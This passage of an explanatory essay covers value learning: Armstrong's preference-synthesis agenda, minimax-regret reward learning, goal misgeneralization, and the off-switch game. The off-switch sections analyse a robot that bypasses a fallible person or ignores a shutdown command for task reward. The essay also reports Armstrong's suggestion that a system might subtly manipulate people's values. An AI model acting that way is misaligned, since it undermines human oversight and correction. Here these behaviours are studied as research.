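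The rule might be a page long and the reward function a million pages, because the detail comes from the program. No rule can carry out step 3 for every possible program, but this one would work for many. Kokotajlo similarly argued that a few bits might mark the boundary between planner and reward, but he was discussing the shortest program for a policy. Armstrong's rule applies to the program the agent actually runs, so it could assign different rewards to two agents that behave identically.

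The rule as described gives the wrong reward for a route planner that minimises travel time. Travel time is a number the program uses to choose every action, so the rule would return it as the reward, implying that longer journeys are better. Requiring the second component to favour higher numbers would fix this, but that requirement is also a normative assumption, since it excludes anti-rational planners.

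The rule would return zero if it were applied to a human brain. Armstrong wants a longer version with many assumptions about how people work, and sees no reason why that version must be as complex as the reward function it extracts. But the construction gives no estimate of how long the longer version would be.

### Building a utility function from partial preferences

By 2019 Armstrong had turned this idea into a research agenda, which he explains in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). Its first part is to find the pieces of a person's preferences, and its second is to assemble them into a utility function.

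Armstrong starts with partial preferences. For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema imagines seeing the film with and without a friend and labels one version as better. This small mental model leaves out almost everything else in the world. Armstrong treats such labels as the person's real preferences, even when the person says or does something different. He acknowledges that this is itself a normative assumption.

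A person has only a few of these models in mind at any moment, so the system has to ask questions, and questions can create preferences that weren't there before. Armstrong therefore restricts the system to what he calls one-step hypotheticals, short questions that don't lead people far from their ordinary state of mind.

The system groups similar preferences and extends them to new situations. A fear of being mugged in a certain alley might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere. The system then weights the preferences by their intensity and adds them up. Preferences about a person's own identity, such as wanting to understand black holes oneself, may need a different formula that prevents any of them from being sacrificed completely. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, raise or lower the weights of other preferences.

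Suppose Maya's wish for a pastry has a weight of 3, her wish to enjoy her dinner has a weight of 2, and the two conflict. She also wants cravings to have less control over her. If this meta-preference halves the weight of the pastry wish to 1.5, the dinner wish outweighs it, but if it removes only a quarter, the pastry wish is still stronger at 2.25. The outcome depends on how the system measures these weights, and Armstrong's agenda describes the measurement only in outline.

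The procedure would correct factual mistakes but not bad values, so a bigot's utility function would still be bigoted. But if someone wants to date a particular person because they falsely believe it will bring happiness and respect, the system would keep the wish for happiness and respect and steer them towards someone else.

Armstrong chose a utility function because he expects other kinds of goals to drift over time or to lose value pointlessly. He rejects reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their preferences until those preferences are consistent, because very simple preferences are the easiest to make consistent and the process could discard much of what people care about. He considers contradictions manageable but missing preferences much harder to handle. For example, when an elected leader starts to behave like a dictator, people may not know whether to resist or wait for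 the next election, because they have never compared those options in such a case.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions the use of preferences to represent human values, arguing that they fail to capture the rich meaning of those values. Another difficulty, according to Armstrong, is that people tend to reject values that a machine announces to them. He suggested involving people in constructing the values, and also that the system might subtly manipulate them towards a result known to be safe. A reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the system even less. Armstrong gave the agenda at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other methods.

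### Are the rules easier to learn than the values?

Charlie Steiner, another value learning researcher, liked the agenda more than most proposals but compared it to early image recognition. Researchers spent years designing features by hand, and large models with more computing power then did better without them. But Steiner did not think predictive training alone would be enough. A system scored only on predicting people is rewarded for describing them in biological detail, while people's values are expressed in broader terms such as "healthy". Today both descriptions may lead to the same recommendations. But a person who wants to be healthy might happily become a cyborg, and a system that had learned to preserve every organ would oppose this.

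Steiner also distrusted relying heavily on meta-preferences, because people often state principles about how to reason that would be disastrous if anyone applied them. A commenter replied that the system could invent cases where its remaining theories disagree and ask people about those. Steiner doubted that people's answers would be consistent enough. Steiner later wrote in *New year, new research agenda post* that nobody yet knew how to do value learning right, even by an impractical method.

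Another researcher objected to Armstrong's claim that researchers can simply extract the assumptions people already use to interpret each other, asking why those assumptions should be easier to learn than the values themselves. A person's judgements about others are also behaviour, produced by some unknown mixture of aims and errors, so Theorem 1 applies to them too. If an observer wrongly believes that Maya wants pastries, a system that copies the observer's rules will copy the mistake. Armstrong answered that the same rules would work for everybody, so researchers would need to extract them only once. His critic accepted that this might save computation but did not think it made the problem conceptually easier.

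Armstrong conceded that extracting the rules is no easier than extracting partial preferences, but he believed both were possible because he defines preferences by mental models rather than behaviour. The critic expected most neuroscientists to say they could not identify such models within ten years, but was more optimistic about this approach than about any other approach to value learning.

Part of this objection no longer applies if the aim is only to predict people's judgements. A system can learn what people would call a mistake as it learns any other behaviour, without separating the judges' values from their errors. Treating those predictions as the standard for what Maya wants is a further step that requires one short normative assumption, and the quality of that standard depends on the judges.

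### Do language models already contain these assumptions?

The text used to train language models contains many examples of people calling their own and other people's choices mistakes, so a model may already be able to make such predictions. *Masked IRL* (2025) describes a related use in robotics. A language model is given an instruction and a demonstration, and marks which features of the situation are relevant. Training then penalises the learned reward function for responding to the irrelevant ones. The language model also helps to interpret vague instructions. In effect, the language model supplies the theory of what doesn't matter that Armstrong found behind judgements of rationality.

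Other experiments give reasons for caution. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people had preferred 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 over 26, and so on. These choices don't show a preference for Tenits, since anyone would take the larger amount. When the models then chose between a safe sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability, they favoured safe sums in the currency people had supposedly preferred.

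A system that made this error about Maya could mistake an obvious choice for a deep preference. But the prompt also included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", which a human reader might take as a hint that people like Tenits more.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models research papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. One paper put the weight of a loss at 1.96 times that of a gain, another at 1.31 and a third at 1.07. In a coin toss for a $6 prize, someone with the first ratio would risk up to about $3.06, and someone with the last up to about $5.61. The models' choices followed the paper they had been given, even though the papers described loss aversion as a bias. However, the models had instructions to answer using only the information provided, which may explain some of this effect.

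These experiments measured what the models chose, not whether they could recognise a mistake. A model might label loss aversion as a bias when asked and still copy it when choosing for someone. Developers who want to use a model's knowledge of human error should therefore ask for explicit judgements rather than rely on its choices. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tests models on loss aversion, among other things, and classifies their answers as rational or human-like. But calling loss aversion a bias is open to dispute, because some people may simply hate losing money, and for them the cautious choice is not a mistake.

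A model's judgements about people can also depend on who the people are. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) examined whether models explain success and failure by internal causes, such as effort and ability, or by external ones, such as luck and task difficulty. When a scenario involved one person, the explanations differed most between men and women. A value learning system with this tendency might blame one person's failed plan on poor planning and another's on bad luck, and so infer different preferences from the same behaviour. Smaller models relied more on external causes and larger ones on internal causes, so switching models could also change the judgement.

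Asking a model to explain itself may not reveal such tendencies. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes experiments in which models that were supposed to choose activities at random favoured particular options. Their reasoning rarely mentioned this, and usually described the choice as random or as close to random as a language model could get.

### Whose judgements count

People disagree about what counts as a mistake partly because of culture. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research from 1984 in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Text from some societies is also far more common in training data than text from others. *Which Humans?* found that older language models' performance on psychological tasks most resembled that of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The resemblance declined with cultural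 distance from those populations, with a correlation of −0.70. A developer who asks a language model what people would call a mistake may therefore get the opinion of a minority of the world's population.

Adding everyone's preferences together doesn't avoid the problem. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong points out that many preferences, such as a wish to spread one's religion, concern other people's lives. A simple sum would give Maya's neighbours a say in what she eats if they felt strongly enough. Armstrong has suggested removing preferences for harming others before adding the rest, but someone would have to decide which preferences those are.

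Another option is to judge which of a person's choices are mistakes by that person's own standards. Armstrong's agenda does this where possible, through meta-preferences. But people have blind spots about their own biases, and few have considered how to weigh their preferences against each other. Armstrong accepts that designers may have to override or fill in people's views on such questions, and asks designers to notice when they do. If Maya has no opinion on whether cravings should count, the designers' default determines whether the app sends her past the bakery.

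## The view that a system should act well without settling it

If every reward function that fits the evidence recommends the same route, an app that chooses routes for Maya can leave open whether her cravings count. If the reward functions disagree, the app can look for a route that does tolerably well under all of them.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one, without estimating how much loss this could cause. They propose keeping the whole set and calculating the potential loss.

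### From feedback to a decision

Suppose Maya plans flawlessly and the app is unsure only about what a pastry is worth to her. Tomorrow, roadworks will make the bakery route 1 point worse than usual, and the app has to recommend a route. The method has five steps.

1. Turn each piece of feedback into a constraint. Maya's ordinary evenings show that a pastry is worth at least 1 point, and her switch to the direct road when roadworks cost 3 points shows that it is worth at most 4.
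2. Keep the reward functions that satisfy every constraint. Here they are the ones with a pastry value between 1 and 4.
3. State what the system will use the reward for, and define a loss for that use. For a choice of route, the loss is regret.
4. For each option, find the largest loss over the feasible set. The direct road could cost 2 points, if a pastry is worth 4. The bakery route could cost 1 point, if a pastry is worth 1.
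5. Choose the option whose largest loss is smallest, which is the bakery route.

In symbols, the method chooses the option x that achieves

min over x of [ max over feasible r of loss(r, x) ]

Lazzati and Metelli call the resulting number, 1 point in this example, the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. If the app may choose at random, sending Maya to the bakery with probability 2/3 lowers the worst expected regret to 2/3 of a point.

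Now suppose Maya says she would still go to the bakery if roadworks subtracted 2 points. A pastry must then be worth at least 3, and the bakery route is best tomorrow under every remaining reward function. The uninformativeness falls to zero, although a pastry could still be worth 3 or 4.

Many kinds of feedback fit this scheme. A demonstration can come from someone who acts optimally or within a known margin of optimal. Lazzati and Metelli add comparisons of policies, in which a person might watch two drivers and say who drives better. This feedback constrains the reward function of the person watching, whatever the drivers want.

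The framework extends the work of Skalse and colleagues, who ask whether all the feasible reward functions lead to the same choice. Feedback either passes or fails this test, regardless of how much a wrong choice would lose. Suppose one feasible reward function assigns two actions values of 1 and 0, and another assigns them 0.99 and 1. The functions rank the actions differently, so the feedback fails the test, but a system that takes the first action can lose at most 0.01.

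### A useful reward function that cannot be true

Sometimes a system has to output a reward function instead of a decision, perhaps because another program will do the planning. Lazzati and Metelli show that the safest reward function to output may lie outside the feasible set.

In their example there are three actions and two candidate reward functions.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Worst regret if a planner uses this row |
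|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second candidate | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Robust choice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The third row contradicts the evidence, since neither candidate ranks action 3 first. Adding every weighted average of the two candidates to the feasible set doesn't remove the contradiction, because action 3 is not the only best action under any of them. But a planner that uses the third row takes action 3 and loses at most half a point. The robust reward function is therefore useful only for limiting the planner's loss, and it would mislead anyone who read it as a description of what the person wants.

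How much the robust choice helps depends on the loss. If the loss is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, the robust choice can at best halve the worst error. For planning, the improvement can be much greater. A reward function that is constant everywhere fits a flawless expert's behaviour and makes every policy optimal, so a planner that relies on it may choose the worst policy. In the same environment, a reward function under which only the expert's policy is optimal leads to no regret.

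### An algorithm and a small test

No single algorithm can solve every problem of this kind. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much a person prefers one policy to another. It searches the feasible set for the largest and smallest possible differences in value between the two policies. The estimate is the midpoint of those two differences, and the uninformativeness is half the distance between them.

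The algorithm was tested on a simulated person, Alice, driving along a three-lane road for five steps. She values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm had to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, which was actually 0.39. It received six pieces of feedback, consisting of demonstrations, comparisons of policies and comparisons of single trips.

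The feasible differences ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm's estimate was 0.20, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward function from the same set could have been wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback had not established which policy Alice preferred. The algorithm's output reflected this uncertainty accurately, but a system that had to act on the result would have needed more feedback. Lazzati and Metelli present the test as an illustration, and they gave the algorithm exact descriptions of the policies and the road, which a real system would have to estimate.

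### Worst case or average

The main alternative to minimax regret is to give each reward function a probability and minimise expected regret. Lazzati and Metelli minimise worst-case regret because, in their setting, the only information about the true reward function is that it is in the feasible set.

Maya's possible craving shows the difference. As before, the bakery route leaves her 3 points worse off on an ordinary evening if she has the craving, and the direct road leaves her 2 points worse off if she doesn't. An app that minimises worst-case regret chooses the direct road or, if it can randomise, sends her to the bakery on 40% of evenings.

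| Probability of a craving | Expected regret of the bakery route | Expected regret of the direct road | Expected regret of the 40% mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 1.98 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The mixture has the same expected regret whatever the probability is, which is useful if nobody knows the probability. If the app has good evidence that cravings are rare, the mixture is wasteful, and always taking the direct road is worse still. Such evidence doesn't change the minimax regret choice unless the evidence rules out a candidate completely.

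Averaging fails when the probabilities are unfounded, and watching Maya's purchases can't correct the probabilities. An app that starts with a 1% probability of a craving will send her to the bakery every evening, and she will lose 3 points each time if the craving is real.

An intermediate approach uses a range of probabilities. If the chance of a craving is between 10% and 30%, the bakery route has the lower expected regret throughout the range, so the app can choose it without an exact figure. If the range includes 40%, the better route depends on the true probability.

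### Minimax regret in training

The same idea can help when it is unclear which goal an agent has learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

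Here the designers know the true reward function, and the worst case ranges over mazes instead of reward functions. An agent that seeks the cheese and one that seeks the corner behave the same way when the cheese is in the corner, but differently in most other mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare training to maximise the average reward over a fixed mix of mazes with training to minimise the largest expected regret that an adversary can cause by choosing the mazes.

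The theorem assumes that training is imperfect and stops at a policy within ε of the best possible score. Suppose total reward in a maze lies between 0 and 1, and distinguishing mazes make up a share α of the training mix. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses nothing in the other mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training on the average score may therefore stop at this policy. With both at 1%, the mouse scores within 0.01 of the best possible in training, but it could lose almost all the available reward if the cheese is usually somewhere else after training. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely.

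Minimax regret rules it out. Because the policy can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze and has a worst-case regret of zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze, including those it encounters after training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three grid worlds. In the second, the mouse could confuse the cheese with the dish that usually held it. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and training mazes usually had 3 keys and 10 chests. A mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting more than it needed when there were 10 keys and 3 chests.

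Ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes produced the wrong goal until distinguishing mazes made up about 10% of the mix in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. The regret-based methods stored mazes in which the agent seemed to do badly and trained on those more often. In the corner world, all of them avoided the wrong goal when only 1% of the mazes were distinguishing. The most advanced version also edited stored mazes to make new ones and calculated the best possible score in each. It avoided the wrong goal in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to 1 distinguishing maze in 100,000.

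That version relied on a simple algorithm that could solve these mazes exactly, and most real systems have no such algorithm. A more realistic version estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current score from the highest score it had achieved in the same maze. In the key world, agents rarely found a high score when there were few chests, so the estimated regret was too low and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

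The methods also had trouble when distinguishing mazes were extremely rare or absent, since an adversary can't choose a maze it never encounters. Edits that could create distinguishing mazes solved this problem even when the original mix contained none. But all the experiments relied on a reward signal that was correct in the unusual mazes. If the designers had not decided whether the mouse should seek the cheese or the corner, regret would have no definite value in those mazes.

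### Asking better questions

When the data from a person is too uninformative for the intended use, the obvious remedy is to ask the person a question. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people teaching a robot can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep it away from the laptop but forget about the person nearby.

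Their robot learns a weight for each feature of the task, such as distance from the laptop. It first uses an earlier method to sort the features into three groups. It keeps the weights for features that the person taught well and discards what it learned about neglected ones. For features that a language model classifies as irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes weights near zero. It then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better, choosing each pair to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. Most of that uncertainty is about the neglected features, so most of the questions are too.

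In simulations, this recovered more of the true reward than a standard method of choosing questions, by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a kitchen task with two neglected features.

Merker and colleagues also tested explanations of which feature the robot was uncertain about. In a study with 12 participants, the new starting weights and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. Participants also found the questions easier to answer with an explanation. However, the researchers had given the robot the correct list of which features were well taught and which were neglected. In simulation, when the robot misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and needed several answers to recover.

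Explanations could also become harmful as the questions continued. If a person thinks only about the robot's distance from people, their answers contain no information about how to weigh that distance against the laptop's safety. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance rose at first and then declined. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening people's attention as the robot learns, but they have not tested when to do so.

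Their robot is designed to learn as much as possible about the weights, whereas Lazzati and Metelli would choose the question with the largest guaranteed reduction in uninformativeness for the task. These rules can select different questions. Suppose the app assigns equal probability to every pastry value from 1 to 4, and tomorrow's roadworks again subtract 1 point. Asking whether a pastry is worth more than 2.5 divides the range in half and yields the most information, but if the answer is no, the app still can't determine which route is better. Asking whether it is worth more than 2 yields slightly less information, but either answer determines the better route.

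### The off-switch game

A system can also propose an action and let the person veto it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this arrangement as the off-switch game. In the game, a robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a human, who either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims only to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are.

Suppose the app thinks there is a 60% chance that the bakery route is 2 points better for Maya this evening and a 40% chance that it is 3 points worse, because she may have to be home early. Only Maya knows which. The expected gains over the direct road are

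- send her to the bakery: 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0
- send her down the direct road: 0
- propose the bakery and let her decide: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

Deferring is best because Maya vetoes the proposal exactly when it would harm her. If she never errs, deferring can't do worse than the other two options, whatever the probabilities are.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a version of this result for a robot that learns from a person's recorded choices. They also cover people who make random errors. A robot that is certain what a fallible person wants never gains by deferring, so it has a reason to bypass them. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to fallible people, but it isn't sufficient. If the app is 95% sure that the bakery is better, the expected gain is 1.75 from acting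 at once and 1.9 from deferring to a flawless Maya. If Maya gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the expected gain from deferring falls to about 1.70, so the app goes ahead without asking.

The case weakens further if answering questions is a burden. If answering a question from the app in the last example loses Maya 0.2 points, the app won't ask, even if she never makes a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their supervisory role should not penalise a system for consulting them.

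Their results don't cover errors like the craving. If the 40% chance of harm comes from a craving instead of an early evening, Maya will approve the bakery every time. Deferring then has an expected gain of 0, the same as acting without permission. The off-switch protects people when they know something the system doesn't, but not from mistakes they make consistently.

### When a person cannot choose

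Benavoli and colleagues argue that a common way of collecting preferences makes people look more error-prone than they are. Developers usually show raters two chatbot answers and require them to pick one. But a rater may care about several things that favor different answers and have no settled way of combining them.

Suppose Maya cares about pleasure and health. The bakery route scores 4 for pleasure and 1 for health, and the direct road scores 1 and 3. If she weights pleasure by w and health by 1 − w, the bakery route scores higher overall when w is above 0.4. If her weight drifts around 0.4 from day to day, her forced choices will switch between the two routes. A system that assumes a single scale will attribute this to random error, which, by the previous argument, gives it less reason to defer to her.

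Benavoli and colleagues address this by letting people answer that they can't compare the options, and by modeling several scales at once. With these preferences, called incomplete, they recover a result similar to the original one. If the person is rational, no other action by the robot is better on every scale than deferring. This is weaker than showing that deferring is best. When the options remain incomparable, their robot takes no action.

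They want no trade-off between obeying shutdown commands and finishing tasks. If obeying a command earns a bonus of 100 points and each unfinished task is worth 10, a robot with 11 tasks left scores higher by ignoring the command. An infinite bonus would prevent this but would also make all the tasks look equally good. They instead use a lexicographic ordering, in which the robot compares options by obedience first and by usefulness only when obedience is equal. They leave open how to build such an ordering into a real system.

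### Caution and computing power

A system that guards against many possible reward functions may do little that is useful. Minimax regret makes this less likely, because doing nothing also causes regret if acting would have helped. Suppose Maya may have a sore foot. If she does, the bakery route is worth −10 and the direct road −9.9. If her foot is fine, the bakery route is worth 1 and the direct road −1. An app that maximises the worst possible value chooses the direct road, because −9.9 is better than −10. An app that minimises the worst regret chooses the bakery route, because it could be at most 0.1 points worse than the direct road, while the direct road could be 2 points worse than the bakery route. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise found that maximising the worst value can allow goal misgeneralization when little reward is available in some situations.

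Absolute priorities are more vulnerable to this objection. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose highest rule is not to kill. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid the robot from driving. They think shutdown is an easier case, because the command is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as they do for a pilot taking over from an autopilot.

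Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computing time Rob-ReL needs grow only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and time steps. But the algorithm stores a separate reward for every combination of the three, which is practical for a three-lane road but impossible for a chatbot, because its states are all the texts it might encounter.

Exact calculation with probabilities is also hard in general, though rough approximations may be enough. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that used only its best estimate never deferred. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty made broadly similar decisions, even though their methods differed in accuracy and in the computation they required.

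### Which reward functions to admit

The guarantees hold only if the true reward function is in the feasible set, and that set depends on what the designers assume about people. In the first example, the app's designers assumed that Maya plans flawlessly, which put the value of a pastry between 1 and 4. If they assume only that each of her choices is within 1 point of the best, the range widens to between 0 and 5, and the worst regret of taking the bakery route tomorrow rises from 1 to 2.

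Designers can always lower the calculated worst case by making a stricter assumption. Lazzati and Metelli accept this when the assumption is realistic enough, but they warn that it replaces an error designers can measure with a misspecification error they can't measure. A low uninformativeness value may therefore result from good feedback or from an overconfident model of the person.

Admitting too many possibilities causes the opposite problem. If the app allows that a pastry might be worth −100 to Maya, perhaps because of an undiagnosed illness, the bakery route could leave her 101 points worse off on an ordinary evening. Under minimax regret, the app then avoids that route almost every evening, however unlikely the illness is. An app that averaged over the possibilities would do the same only if it gave the illness a probability above about 2%.

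The recommendation can even depend on the choice of units. Dividing every number in the craving explanation by 10 doesn't change how Maya behaves under it, but it reduces the possible regret of the bakery route from 3 points to 0.3. The possible regret of the direct road is still 2 points under the other explanation, so the recommendation switches to the bakery. Averaging has the same weakness. Lazzati and Metelli require each reward to lie between 0 and 1, which limits the effect, but this requirement is an assumption about how strongly people can care about things.

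If the designers assume nothing about the planner, the feasible set contains every reward function, and no policy can guarantee less than half the maximum regret. So even if the system never settles on one explanation of Maya's behavior, someone still has to decide which explanations it should consider.

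## Can an exhaustive search find the right assumptions?

A computer could help designers decide which explanations a system should consider. It could list every planner and every reward function, apply each candidate assumption in turn, and calculate how much regret each assumption might lead to. No published study appears to have run such a search scoring assumptions by regret, but the definitions that Armstrong and Mindermann use are precise enough to build a five-step procedure for it.

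1. List the candidate reward functions and the candidate planners.
2. Keep every planner-reward pair that produces the observed policy.
3. Write each candidate assumption as a test that a pair either passes or fails. Apply the tests one at a time, starting from the full list of compatible pairs each time.
4. Record which reward function has the most planners left under each assumption.
5. Find the best policy for that reward function, and calculate its regret under every other reward function that still has a planner.

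Similar searches exist on a smaller scale. Armstrong's example of the sword and the phone is effectively a search by hand over two planners, and the restaurant study by Evans and colleagues compared six.

### An illustration with three tastes

As a made-up example, suppose Maya buys a croissant every Saturday, and an app has to order for her next week. She may like only croissants, only buns or only tarts. The pastry she likes is worth 1 to her and the other two are worth 0. The bakery also sells a mixed box, which is worth 0.6 to her whichever pastry she likes. That makes three possible reward functions and four policies.

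A planner specifies what Maya would buy under each of the three tastes. With four options for each taste, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. If she likes croissants, her planner must assign a croissant to that taste but can assign anything to the other two, so 4 × 4 = 16 planners fit. The same calculation gives 16 for buns and 16 for tarts, so counting planners doesn't favour any of the three tastes.

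A choice is correct if it is the best one for the taste in question, and an error otherwise. Buying the box is always an error, though a mild one. Two possible assumptions are that Maya's planner makes at most one error across the three tastes (the one-error rule) or that it makes at most one correct choice (the one-success rule).

The one-error rule leaves 7 planners if she likes croissants. Buying a croissant is then correct, so the planner may be right about both other tastes (1 planner) or wrong about one of them (2 tastes × 3 wrong options = 6 planners). If she likes buns, buying a croissant is an error, so the planner must be right about both other tastes. That leaves only 1 planner, and the same is true if she likes tarts.

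The one-success rule leaves 9 planners if she likes croissants, because the planner must be wrong about both other tastes (3 × 3). If she likes buns, the rule excludes only the one planner out of 16 that is right about both other tastes, which leaves 15. The number for tarts is also 15.

If every remaining pair is equally likely, these counts become probabilities. Under the one-error rule, Maya likes croissants with probability 7/9, so ordering one has an expected regret of 2/9, or about 0.22. Under the one-success rule, the probability is 9/39 and the expected regret is about 0.77. The box has a regret of 0.4 in every case. The table adds three more assumptions.

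| Assumption | Planners left (croissants, buns, tarts) | Expected regret of a croissant | Of a bun or a tart | Of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16, 16, 16 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| At most one error | 7, 1, 1 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| No error loses more than 0.5 | 4, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| At most one correct choice | 9, 15, 15 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| No correct choices | 0, 9, 9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
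| Different tastes lead to different purchases | 6, 6, 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

An app that follows the one-error rule orders a croissant. The regret is 1 if Maya likes buns or tarts, and the rule hasn't excluded either taste. An app that follows the one-success rule finds buns and tarts tied. If it orders a bun, the regret is 1 if Maya likes croissants or tarts.

By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, no policy can have a worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy. This bound doesn't apply here because its proof requires the list to include the negative of every reward function on it, and Maya's list contains a taste for croissants but no dislike of them. The worst policy has a regret of 1, so the bound would be 0.5, but the box's regret never exceeds 0.4.

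Suppose the list also includes a dislike of each pastry. If Maya dislikes croissants and is neutral about the rest, a croissant is worth −1, the box −0.6, and a bun or tart 0. The box then has a regret of 0.6, and the bound holds again. An app can reduce the regret to exactly 0.5 by ordering the box five times in eight and otherwise picking one of the three pastries at random. The box looked safer before only because the designers had left dislikes off the list, although nothing Maya did justified leaving them off.

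### Conclusions that survive every assumption

The search is most useful for showing which disagreements matter. Neither a bun nor a tart is the best order in any row of the table, so people who hold any of these six positions can agree not to order either. A croissant is better than the box exactly when the probability that Maya likes croissants is above 60%. The search also identifies assumptions that don't help distinguish between the tastes. For example, assuming that different tastes lead to different purchases removes 30 of the 48 compatible pairs but leaves the three tastes tied.

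The closest published procedure comes from economics. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, consider a person who ranks the same options differently on different occasions. They assume the person has one true ranking, which some mental process distorts. For each theory of that process, they list the rankings that someone with a given true ranking might display. They then reject theories that can't produce the data and collect the true rankings that remain possible under the others.

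In one of their examples, with pastries in place of letters, a customer always looks at an apple tart, a brioche and a croissant in that order. On Mondays he takes the croissant if there is one, and otherwise the apple tart. On Fridays he takes the apple tart if there is one, and otherwise the croissant. Perhaps he takes the first pastry that meets his standards, which vary from day to day, and goes back to the best one if none does. This theory fits only if he truly prefers the croissant to the apple tart and the apple tart to the brioche. On Fridays his standards are lower, so he stops at the apple tart.

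In another version of the theory, he takes the last pastry he looked at if none is good enough. His behaviour on Mondays rules this out. He passes over the apple tart and the brioche to reach the croissant, so neither can be good enough. When only those two are available, he should therefore take the brioche, but he takes the apple tart.

Data can reject this theory because it predicts something about behaviour. The one-error and one-success rules are compatible with anything Maya might buy, so data can't reject them. Rubinstein and Salant suggest that a probabilistic version of their method could select the theory that fits best, but fit can't separate pairs that predict the same purchase. Rubinstein and Salant also assume that the details that change a person's choices, such as the day of the week, don't affect the person's welfare.

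Another of their examples shows why the search should look for agreement among explanations, not just among choices. Someone ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and as d, b, a, c on another, placing b above a both times. Suppose that anyone who reverses two options that are far apart in their true ranking also reverses everything between them. Then the true ranking must be either c, a, b, d or d, a, b, c, so the person actually prefers a to b. According to Rubinstein and Salant, Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman (2007) had already used a safer method, which is to find all the rankings that could have produced a person's choices and accept only the conclusions on which those rankings agree.

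### Why the search can't rank the assumptions

Choosing the assumption whose recommendation has the lowest expected regret favors confident assumptions, whether or not the confidence is justified, because each assumption supplies the probabilities for its own score. In the table, this method would choose the assumption that no error loses more than 0.5, which has a regret of zero. Everitt and colleagues considered a similar assumption about faulty reward sensors, that the observed reward is always close to the true one. They thought it seemed natural but rejected it because it was false in every example they had started with.

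Using one assumption to score another doesn't help either, because somebody still has to decide which assumption's probabilities to use. For example, the one-error rule recommends a croissant, which has an expected regret of 0.22 under that rule's probabilities and 0.77 under those of the one-success rule.

An average over assumptions depends on which ones the designers include, even when Maya's behaviour stays the same. If they weight the one-error and one-success rules equally, the probability that Maya likes croissants is about 50%, and the app orders the box. If they add the assumption that no error loses more than 0.5, the probability rises to 67% and the app orders a croissant. If they also add the assumption that she never chooses correctly, the probability falls back to 50% and the app orders the box again.

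Searching every possible assumption doesn't show whether Maya prefers croissants or buns, so somebody has to shorten the list before a search is useful. An assumption here is any rule that keeps some of the 48 compatible pairs and discards the rest, so there are 2^48 possible rules, or about 280 trillion. One of them keeps only the pairs in which Maya likes buns but buys croissants out of embarrassment. Every rule that favours croissants has a matching rule that favours buns, with the two tastes swapped, so the full set of rules favours each taste equally often.

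Counting planners also involves an assumption about people, because it treats all planners as equally likely. Suppose the bakery adds 96 items that Maya would never want, so that she has 100 options. Under the one-error rule, the number of planners for a taste for croissants rises from 7 to 199, because there are now 99 ways to be wrong about each of the other tastes. Buns and tarts still have one planner each, so the probability that she likes croissants rises from 78% to 99%, although nobody has learned anything about her.

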